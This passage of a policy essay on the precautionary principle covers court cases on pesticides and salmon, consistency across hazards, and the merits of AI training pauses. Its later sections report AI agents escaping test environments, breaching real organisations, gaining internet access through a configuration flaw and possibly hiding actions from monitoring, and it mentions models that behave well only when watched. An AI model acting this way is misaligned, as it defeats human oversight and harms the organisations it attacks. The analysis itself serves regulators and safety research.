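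Probability creates a similar problem even when the catastrophe is all-or-nothing. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong but that CERN could not justifiably have been 100% certain of it. If not running the experiment carried no such risk, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon it, however small the chance of catastrophe and however much physicists would learn. CERN could have ignored probabilities below some very low limit. But then one more dissenting professor's testimony might have pushed its estimate just over the limit, and a tiny difference would again have determined the decision. Making the limit vague leads back to circles or paralysis.

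The trilemma is most damaging to the lexical rule when the rule is taken as an account of what is truly better or worse. Stefánsson acknowledges that the trilemma depends on unrealistically exact predictions, and that officials with little time and poor data may still do better with the lexical rule than by calculating expected utility. He advises using the rule cautiously rather than abandoning it.

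Efficiency has a similar weakness, because a measure that misses the target by one illness is inadequate however much it would save. A strict cutoff is easier to defend for a target than for a theory of value. A speed limit has to be set somewhere so that drivers and the police know what it is, even though driving at 51 kilometres an hour is not categorically worse than driving at 50. If the last small margin of a target proves very expensive to meet, a government can openly revise the target, an option the lexical rule does not give it.

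### Legal proportionality in court

Legal proportionality, unlike Steel's efficiency, can rule out even the least costly adequate measure. The General Court of the European Union applied precaution and proportionality together in a group of cases about insecticides and bees.

In 2013 the European Commission restricted three insecticides, clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid, because of the risks they posed to bees. It banned their use on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape and sunflowers, but still allowed them in greenhouses and for some treatments after flowering. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued, and in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), which concerned both precaution and proportionality, the court rejected all their claims, including complaints about their right to property and their freedom to conduct a business. In reasoning close to the meta-rule, quoted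 in Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, the court said that where the science is uncertain, institutions may protect health and the environment without waiting until the "reality and seriousness" of the risks are fully apparent.

On the same day, the court largely upheld a case brought by the manufacturer BASF over a fourth insecticide, fipronil. The Commission had limited its use to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, that farmers harvest before they flower. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) explains that the court annulled these restrictions because the Commission had imposed them without a prior impact assessment. New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* reports that the court found the Commission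 had breached the precautionary principle by not first comparing how acting and not acting would affect the various interests at stake.

The court struck down the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had not compared action with inaction, not because anyone had shown that the restrictions cost too much. The ruling had little effect on farmers, since BASF had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment. But the court treated the comparison, which was among the conditions in the Commission's own 2000 Communication, as a duty that courts will enforce.

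This duty would conflict with the meta-rule if the Commission had to prove that the benefits of a restriction exceed its costs. The Bayer judgment makes that reading unlikely, because the court let the Commission act before the risks were fully apparent. An authority can meet the duty by describing the likely effects of restricting and of not restricting as well as the evidence allows, even if it cannot quantify them.

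The duty goes beyond efficiency. In the three-option example, a government following efficiency rules out "no restriction" because of the 5% risk, then compares only the costs of licensing and the pause. Under the fipronil judgment, it would also have to assess the effects of "no restriction" on everyone, including the people who would benefit from it.

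## Treating comparable hazards alike

An authority can pass every test so far and still treat two nearly identical hazards very differently, for example by setting a strict safety target for one pesticide and a loose one for a chemically similar pesticide. Cross-hazard consistency rules this out unless a relevant difference between the pesticides explains it.

Resnik's *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004) defends a version of the precautionary principle for doctors and patients, in which people should take reasonable measures to avoid serious and plausible threats. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on factors that include its benefits and harms, realism, proportionality and consistency. A doctor who warns patients about one drug because of a few reports of liver damage, but not about another drug with similar reports, would therefore need to explain why.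 But because Resnik wants people to balance these factors, a large enough benefit could presumably outweigh some inconsistency. Steel's requirements are stricter, since officials must discard any precaution that fails one of them.

The rules on blood donation show that applying consistency requires deciding what to compare. For about ten days after someone catches HIV, tests cannot detect the virus in their blood, so health agencies also use questionnaires to exclude risky donors. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne describe how agencies long excluded all men who have sex with men, because HIV is more common in that group, while asking heterosexual donors about risky behaviour such as a recent change of partner. The rule looks consistent if officials compare groups, because the group with more infections faces the stricter rule. But a man with one long-term male partner may be a safer donor than a heterosexual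 who passes the questionnaire, so the rule looks inconsistent if officials compare individuals. Comparing individuals seems better here, since the danger to a patient comes from one donor's blood. Asking every donor the same questions about recent partners would remove the inconsistency without ignoring the risk.

### Birch's four tests

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate. He devised them for cases where nobody knows whether a being can feel pain or pleasure, such as an octopus or a patient left unresponsive by a brain injury. But he illustrates them with pandemics and pesticides, and they work as a general method. Officials apply the tests in order and set aside any measure that fails one.

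- *Permissibility in principle*: the measure could be ethically acceptable in the right circumstances, given the public's shared values. Birch excludes any measure that violates an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, but he expects very few proposals to fail.
- *Adequacy*: the measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible measure can do this, it must reduce the risk as much as any of them can.
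- *Reasonable necessity*: the measure imposes no harms or costs beyond those reasonably necessary for adequacy. For example, the European Union banned three insecticides to protect bees, and thought that banning every synthetic pesticide would be excessive for that purpose.
- *Consistency*: society can reconcile the measure with its attitude to other risks, including any that the measure creates.

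The second part of the adequacy test fills a gap in Steel's efficiency criterion. In the previous section's three-option example, efficiency gave no basis for choosing between licensing and a pause when the target was 0.5%, because both missed it. Under Birch's test, the pause is adequate because no permissible option leaves less than its 0.9% risk. Licensing fails even if it costs a millionth as much, the kind of extreme result the lexical rule produces. If officials then decided that the cost of the pause was not reasonably necessary, no option would pass. To choose licensing, they would have to go back and accept a 1% risk, or reject the pause as impermissible in principle.

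Birch would give these decisions to a panel of about 150 citizens, chosen at random to represent the population. They would deliberate in small groups over about six days. Experts would estimate how much each measure is likely to reduce the risk and say how confident they are in those estimates. The citizens would decide what risk is acceptable and whether the burdens of each measure are justified, because Birch thinks nobody is an expert on how to rank conflicting values.

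The panel needs specific options. In the Climate Assembly UK, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management, but nobody asked them to choose between specific policies. At the 2019 election, the main parties' proposals ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year. Experts who draw up a short list can leave out options they dislike, so Birch would publish the list in advance and let outside groups force the panel to consider feasible additions.

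Having a panel choose the target partly answers Munthe's objection that Steel gives no ethical basis for choosing one. A panel gives the choice democratic support, although it can still choose badly. Panels also create a problem of consistency, because one that deals with pesticides and another that deals with AI may accept very different levels of risk without knowing it.

### What the consistency test compares

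The consistency test is meant to expose such differences through several kinds of comparison. Officials compare how they treat similar hazards or similar beings. In animal welfare, for example, they should protect vertebrates better than invertebrates only if the evidence justifies it. They also compare a measure with past policy and with other measures in force at the same time. In the summer of 2020, for instance, the British government encouraged people to return to indoor restaurants while preparing for a second wave of Covid-19. Finally, they check whether a measure creates a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it, which is close to Steel's self-consistency. Birch's "consistency" therefore includes both requirements that Steel and Resnik give that name.

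Birch disagrees with the European Commission about consistency with past policy. He thinks requiring it favours whatever governments did before, which is a particular problem when the evidence is changing quickly. His panel may break with precedent if it does so knowingly and has good reasons.

Birch is also more flexible than Steel about the dangers a precaution creates. Closing schools can slow a virus, but critics argued that closures exposed children to abuse, isolation and lost learning, and that precaution therefore required open schools. He would first look for a response that is proportionate to both dangers. If there is none, the panel must judge which danger is worse and give it priority. In the dam example, a panel could half-empty the reservoir and accept the smaller risk from drought, which officials could not justify under Steel's preferred version.

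This flexibility makes the results harder to predict. In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a fuller explanation of how Birch's framework leads to different recommendations in different cases. For example, Birch thinks there is a realistic possibility that both octopuses and adult insects can suffer, but he proposes banning octopus farms and licensing insect farms. His reason is that octopus farms are very unlikely to meet reasonable welfare standards. But a panel without an agreed list of relevant differences could find a reason for almost any difference in treatment.

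### The Australian salmon case

Trade law has a more rigid procedure. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Each member may choose its own level of protection but must support its restrictions with science. Geistfeld (2001), in *Implementing the Precautionary Principle*, describes a dispute over the European Union's ban on American beef from hormone-treated cattle. The organisation's Appellate Body held that the Union could not justify the ban merely by invoking the precautionary principle.

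Article 5.5 of the agreement adds a form of consistency across hazards. Members must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels of protection they choose in different situations, if these lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body applied this rule in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998). Canada had challenged an Australian ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. Australia defended the ban as protection against fish diseases, but it allowed imports of live ornamental fish and of frozen herring for use as bait.

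The Appellate Body first considered whether the situations were comparable. Australia argued that comparable situations had to involve the same set of diseases, but the judges held that one shared disease of concern was enough. They then found that the levels of protection differed, since Australia banned salmon but let in the other fish under much milder controls. The difference was arbitrary because the bait and ornamental fish posed at least as great a risk as the salmon. Bait, for example, goes straight into the water, while most imported salmon is eaten.

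Last, the judges had to decide whether the difference in treatment amounted to a disguised restriction on trade. The difference was arbitrary and large, and Australia had no proper risk assessment to support the ban. A draft government report in 1995 had recommended admitting some Canadian salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban. Australia also had no similarly strict controls on moving salmon within the country. Taking these signs together, the judges concluded that the ban breached Article 5.5.

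This order of steps is useful outside trade law. One shared danger is enough to make two situations comparable, so a government can't avoid the comparison by listing minor differences. It can still rely on those differences later, but it has to show that they justify treating the situations differently. Article 5.5 is narrower than a general requirement of consistency across hazards, because an arbitrary difference in treatment can breach it only if it affects a foreign seller.

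### Dividing a budget among catastrophes

Treating hazards alike can still mean spending different amounts on each. Steel and Bartha's paper on trade-offs is about how to divide resources when several catastrophes are possible. According to Stefánsson, their model implies that we should minimise the expected number of catastrophes if they are equally bad and more than one can occur. Some catastrophes, most clearly human extinction, are "terminal", meaning that nothing afterwards makes any difference. For these, the model implies that we should minimise the probability of one occurring.

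These two aims can require different spending. Suppose that catastrophes A and B are independent and equally bad, with probabilities *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, and that a government has enough money to reduce only one of the risks. The expected number of catastrophes is *p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *p*ᵦ).

| Spending | Risk of A | Risk of B | Expected number | Probability of at least one |
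|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 68% |
| All on A | 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 60% |
| All on B | 60% | 8% | 0.68 | 63.2% |

If people can recover from either catastrophe, the government should spend the money on B, because it removes 12 percentage points of risk there and only 10 from A. If both are terminal, it should spend the money on A. Preventing B then helps only if A does not happen either, which has a probability of 40%, so removing 12 points from B's risk raises the chance of survival by only 4.8 points. Removing 10 points from A's risk raises it by 8. If every risk in the table were much smaller, say a hundredth as large, spending on B would be better by both measures.

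In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck show that society should also be willing to pay more to avert one catastrophe when others are possible. In their model, the other catastrophes reduce what people can expect to consume in the future, and consumption matters more to people who have less of it. But one risk of extinction makes it less valuable to reduce another, because people are less likely to survive to benefit.

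Calling two catastrophes "equally bad" settles much of the comparison in advance. Steel and Bartha suggest that each death might count as a catastrophe when doctors must choose which Covid patients to treat. Stefánsson accepts this for a small intensive care unit, but not for a government setting policy for a whole society. Officials therefore have to agree on the scale of harm they are counting before they compare budgets.

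### A procedure for comparing hazards

The procedure suggested here starts with hazards that share at least one serious danger, as in the salmon case. Officials describe each hazard by its severity, its reversibility, the quality of the evidence, who bears the risk and how controllable it is. Then they compare the existing precautions and look for a difference between the hazards that explains each difference in treatment. They should choose these criteria before looking at the precautions, or they may pick the ones that excuse the rules they already have.

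The bioethicist Michael Selgelid uses similar headings in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a paper he wrote for the US National Institutes of Health. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to prepare for pandemics. Selgelid's eight criteria for judging it include how manageable the risks are, how good the evidence is, and whether the risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit. He treats each criterion as a matter of degree, which suits comparing hazards better than pass-or-fail tests do, since two hazards are rarely alike in every respect.

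Officials need to take particular care with the quality of the evidence because scientists often give a range of estimates. Geistfeld argues that uncertainty should not disadvantage potential victims, so regulators should use the estimate those people would reasonably prefer, usually the higher one. Whether or not officials accept this, they should choose estimates in the same way for every hazard. If experts estimate the risk from each of two hazards at between 0% and 10%, with 2% most likely, an official who uses 10% for one and 2% for the other will make the first look five times as dangerous even though the evidence is identical.

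The table applies the procedure to three technologies.

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear power | Research that enhances pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Disputed, up to human extinction | Many deaths and long-term contamination | A pandemic that could kill millions |
| Reversibility | Developers can withdraw models they host but not copies that others hold | Operators can shut a plant, but contamination can last for decades | Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading widely |
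| Evidence | Capability tests and some incidents, but no well-tested model of a catastrophe | Decades of operation, several major accidents and detailed engineering models | Past pandemics and laboratory mishaps, with disputed estimates |
| Who bears the risk | Potentially everyone | Mainly people near a plant or downwind of it | Potentially everyone |
| Controllability | Software is easy to copy, but the largest training runs need huge data centres | A small number of large, visible sites | Many laboratories, working with tiny quantities |

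Nuclear power has the most exact safety criteria of the three. Operators need a licence, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes numerical targets. For a new site, it expects the annual chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be no higher than one in 100,000, with a long-term objective of one in 10 million. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the American rules on pathogen research set a comparable figure. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need official permission to release a model.

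Copying the British figure into AI law would be a mistake at present. Nuclear engineers can estimate from long records how often pumps and valves fail, although operators' mistakes are harder to predict. Nobody has similar records for catastrophes caused by AI, some of which would depend on what attackers decide to do. A developer could not show that its model met a limit of one in 100,000, so the limit would effectively ban every model, which is strong precaution. A regulator could instead borrow the practice of making operators write a safety case for independent experts to check.

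Weak evidence explains why AI rules have no such number, but it does not by itself justify lighter rules. If the threat is serious, uncertainty is not a valid reason for inaction under the meta-rule. A government that regulates AI more lightly than nuclear power needs another reason, such as the belief that the worst outcomes are too unlikely or that the restrictions would cost too much.

### What the pathogen rules imply for AI

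Research that enhances pathogens is a closer match for AI. Both can help people defend themselves or attack others, and the worst harm from either could spread worldwide from one place. In 2012, scientists published experiments that made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014, after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in government laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review of such experiments before funding them. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

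The laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause even though they did not cause an epidemic. AI agents have since broken out of a test and into a real company, Hugging Face, also without causing mass harm. Anyone who thinks the pause was reasonable therefore has some reason to support restrictions on comparable AI work. But the pause covered only a narrow class of virology experiments, so its closest counterpart would cover particular dangerous AI capabilities or experiments rather than AI development in general.

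The pathogen rules are also inconsistent, because the 2014 pause applied only to government-funded work, even though the same experiment is just as dangerous when a company pays for it. This gap would matter much more for AI, since private companies fund most frontier models and a rule tied to public money would miss nearly all of them.

### Open and closed models

The same questions apply within AI. An *open model* is one whose internal numbers the developer publishes, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. A *closed model* stays on computers that the developer controls. Open and closed models that are equally capable could help cause equally severe harm, but only the closed model's developer can monitor how people use it, add safeguards later or withdraw it. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards and keep their copies indefinitely.

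These differences can justify stricter precautions for open models, just as a difference between live fish and fillets can justify stricter quarantine for live fish. Officials would still apply the same safety target to open and closed models, but an open model may have to be less capable to meet it, because fewer safeguards are available after release. A closed model with poor security deserves some of the same caution, because thieves who copied it would have the same lasting control over it as users of an open model.

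Openness can also help safety, since outside researchers can study the model closely and find faults its developer missed. The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, but not if they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This seems reasonable, because it matters little that a model can't be recalled if it can't do much harm.

A ban on all open models would repeat the mistake in the blood donation rules, because it would stop a weak open model and allow a dangerous closed one. Officials can avoid this by asking the same questions about every model, including what it can do, who could remove its safeguards and whether anyone could withdraw it.

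Comparable hazards are harder to treat alike when an equally dangerous open model is already in circulation. Restricting a second one then prevents little additional harm, so officials have a reason to treat it more leniently. But leniency rewards developers who wait for someone else to release a dangerous model first. A series of such releases could also raise the overall danger if officials judged each only by the little it added. They should therefore compare each new model with the safety target as well as with models already available.

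### Large and small developers

A model is no less dangerous because a small company trained it. A law California passed in 2025 nevertheless places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and lighter duties on smaller developers that use as much training computation. Revenue is easy to check, and a fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden for a small company. Large developers also tend to have more users, so a fault in one of their models may harm more people.

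Revenue is still only a rough indication of risk. It works while the most capable models come from the richest companies, but fails when a small company trains a dangerous model or modifies an open one. Pathogen researchers had a similar argument after the ferret experiments. Some critics wanted all such work done in laboratories with the highest level of containment. Others objected that this could needlessly raise costs and unfairly exclude researchers in poorer countries.

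The objection supports making safety cheaper, but it is a weak reason to accept more danger from companies that can't afford it. A government could reduce the burden on small developers without loosening their safety target. It could pay for their tests, much as it could help small water companies remove arsenic, and it could exempt developers of any size whose models are clearly too weak to threaten the target.

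### When existing rules disagree

If officials find that AI has lighter rules than nuclear power and no relevant difference explains it, they can restore consistency by tightening the rules on AI, loosening those on nuclear power, or doing some of both. Australia had the same choice, because Article 5.5 does not fix a level of protection. It later admitted salmon under conditions and tightened its rules on bait and ornamental fish. Birch likewise leaves it to the panel to decide whether to break with past practice or reconsider its response to the new risk.

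Regulators can use the better-studied hazard as the standard, as the European Commission does when it compares new measures with those in areas where the data are complete. But a well-studied hazard can still be badly regulated. Scientists may know how much radiation escapes from a nuclear plant while the government spends far too much, or too little, on reducing it. Strict nuclear rules may even cause more deaths if they lead a country to burn more coal. Officials should therefore check that the existing rules are internally consistent and efficient before using them as a model.

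They can also ask where additional effort would do the most good. Suppose another €10 million spent on AI safety would prevent more expected harm than the last €10 million spent on nuclear safety. If people can recover from the catastrophes, the allocation results favour moving money from nuclear safety to AI safety. As with the lexical rule, a rough ranking is enough to support this move only when the difference is large.

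Always tightening the weaker rule would be dangerous because each comparison would bring another technology up to the strictest standard in force, even a mistaken one, and the result would approach strong precaution. If regulators instead always loosened the stricter rule, companies could exploit this by pointing to the most lightly regulated hazard and demanding equal treatment. Consistency also doesn't ensure adequate protection, since a government could neglect every hazard equally.

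Officials can avoid both habits by setting a common safety target for a danger the hazards share, such as the deaths of 1,000 or more people, and checking each set of rules against it. Nuclear rules might turn out stricter than the target requires and AI rules too weak, or the reverse. Officials can then tell which rules to tighten or relax, but they must defend the target itself, because consistency cannot determine how much safety is worth paying for.

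## Applying the tests to AI pauses

An AI pause can be a two-week halt to part of one company's training, a coordinated stop that ends once certain conditions hold, or a moratorium with no end date. These have very different burdens and side effects, so each should be assessed separately.

All three can be tested under the same version of the precautionary principle. The harm condition is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism. The mechanism has three steps: developers build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The first step is still largely a forecast. The other two have some support from incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and escaped their test environments, although people then stopped them.

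### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026. The first halt followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the company's models also hacked four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, preliminary evidence that the unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Meanwhile, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run to wait for evidence from smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

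The second halt began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

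Anthropic's halts were narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's August halt satisfies the meta-rule, because the company acted before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI now applies similar reasoning to individual alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This is close to strong precaution, but pausing one activity by mistake does little harm.

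Halts this short are also unlikely to fail the self-consistency test, since a less careful competitor can't gain much in 11 days. Adequacy is more doubtful. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the August repairs had left at least one route open. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A company that decides for itself when it is safe to resume has a commercial reason to resume early.

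A company's halt also leaves its competitors free to continue. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Such a halt can adequately address a flaw in the company's own security, but not a danger that any frontier developer could create.

### Proposals for a coordinated pause

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the request.

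In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek wider agreement with authoritarian ones. He does not want training to stop. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

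In November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. The commentator thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this assumes competent operations and moderate caution are enough, and called Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". In the terms of the tests, they disagree about whether a slower pace with good safeguards is adequate to meet the target. If it isn't, only stricter measures remain to be compared on cost.

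The AI Futures Project's first option is a pause in which the US government makes frontier companies stop improving their models, including models they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap, so it has a built-in exit condition. It ends when the government can introduce workable rules that let training resume. These could be minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a limit on which models may assist AI research, or eventually a cap on risk.

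Governments have not adopted any of this. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call and that the Chinese response dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September contains no penalties and does not address the speed of development, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by the economist Li Gan.

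### The case for an open-ended moratorium

The strongest argument for a moratorium puts the burden of proof on developers. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares releasing a powerful new model to a taxi driver who jumps a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk of human extinction is small. He thinks they have failed to do so, and that the present risk is a double-digit percentage.

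He does not say exactly how small the risk must be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save people from other catastrophes. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit has to cover all the models together, as with the farm chemicals in the section on efficiency.

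Häggström also explains why developers cannot meet the burden of proof by testing. Tests can't cover every situation, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while people are watching. But if no available test can show that a model is safe, a ban that lasts until someone proves safety has no foreseeable end. Some proponents of an international halt would therefore build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI work before stopping frontier development.

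A moratorium that rests on this burden of proof is a form of strong precaution, and opponents can make the same demand of it, since nobody can show that an indefinite worldwide halt would be safe either. But Häggström's argument for caution doesn't depend on this burden of proof. Someone who thinks the risk is above 10% can support a long halt because it seems much less dangerous than continuing.

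### What a pause can achieve

Extra time makes AI safer only if people learn something useful during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, *F*, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard λ is the monthly rate at which an irreversible loss of control would occur:

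λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h*(*F*) is the danger of operating a model with capability *F*. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it grows with the speed of progress, *Ḟ*. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both dangers. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period.

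In this model, developing more slowly makes matters worse if safety research achieves nothing. The developer still takes every step, so the total danger of advancing stays the same, but people are exposed to each AI model for longer.

Most of the scenario's key numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the developer spends 5% of it on safety. He chooses a productivity for safety research that matches the Project's judgement that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. On that assumption, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

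A regulator in the model promises that the hazard will never exceed about 0.049 a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. Before any protection, the final AI model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling. Producing enough safety knowledge to close this gap takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

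Gan proposes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at the 69% minimum and 2% at the assumed level. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

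Better evidence about safety research reduces the value lost to the policy. A regulator who could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed could shorten the first phase to 7.5 months and let the developer serve customers afterwards. This would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%. Among policies of this kind, this is the one to choose on grounds of efficiency, although the one that loses more value is safer.

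Gan also compares six simpler rules. The table shows how each would change the risk in the worst case, where safety research produces no knowledge.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Effect on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | Reserve computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves less for capability research | Rises by 5.4 percentage points |
| Pause for customers | Stop all research and use all computing power for customers | Falls by 4.7 points if a one-year pause starts at once, but rises if the pause starts after month 12.8 |
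| Pause for safety | Stop capability research and move its computing power to safety research | The same as for the other pause |
| Older research models | Use only models from some months earlier to assist capability research | Rises by 16.8 points |
| Safety share from customers | Move computing power from customers to safety, and leave capability research alone | No change |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard would exceed the ceiling | The developer can never finish without breaking the ceiling |

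When safety research does work, its effect depends on how productive it is and how long its results remain useful. Across ten sets of assumptions, a pause for safety lowered the risk by between 21 and 68 points, and minimum shares lowered it by between 15 and 71. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24.

The best time to start a pause also depends on these assumptions. In the main scenario it is the beginning, when a one-year pause for safety, followed by the original development path, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early is useless later, the best time is month 9.2. But starting then lowers the risk only slightly more than starting at the beginning (47.9 points compared with 44.8).

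These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, as Gan says, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. He used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra, and checked its output himself. Gan's model leaves out the rival's behaviour and assumes that developers obey the rules. Its more reliable result is that a pause and a slowdown can have opposite effects on risk, and that both effects depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

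### A less careful rival

If one country pauses alone, a less careful rival could take the lead and then lose control of its own AI systems. The pause could therefore plausibly cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. As with the dam, a version of the principle that applies whenever there is a plausible mechanism for harm can't recommend such a pause, even if the pause makes catastrophe less likely overall.

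The danger depends on how far ahead the leading country is. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A three-month national pause would therefore carry much less of this risk than a three-year one. The AI Futures Project adds that a pause in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another paper by Gan, warns that domestic pacing can raise the risk worldwide.

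Competition between companies also makes voluntary restraint unreliable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race between companies that carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If each company devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety but keeps racing, the risk is still 53.6%. If they devote the same share under a common rule that binds them all, the risk is 4.1%. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold in the model, because each company would gain by breaking it.

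Supporters of a pause can reply that this is a reason to bind more developers rather than let them race. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China and protect models from theft. These safeguards make a rival's lead less likely, but they could make China less willing to sign an agreement.

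### Computing power that accumulates

Companies that keep buying chips during a pause can progress faster after it ends than they could have before it. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has warned that this could cause very rapid progress once an international agreement expires. Accumulated computing power also makes cheating easier. At the growth rate in Gan's scenario, a secret project that began a year into a pause would have four times the computing power of one that began at the start, and could reach the frozen frontier sooner. For this reason, *Agreements Have a Clock* describes compute growth as a clock that runs during a pause.

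The evidence that a later jump makes catastrophe more likely is weaker than the warning suggests. In Gan's scenario, the jump lowers the risk if the pause comes early enough. A one-year pause at the start, during which safety research achieves nothing, adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the developer waits, but then removes 0.201 because the developer passes through each later, more dangerous stage more quickly. This explains the fall of 4.7 points in the table.

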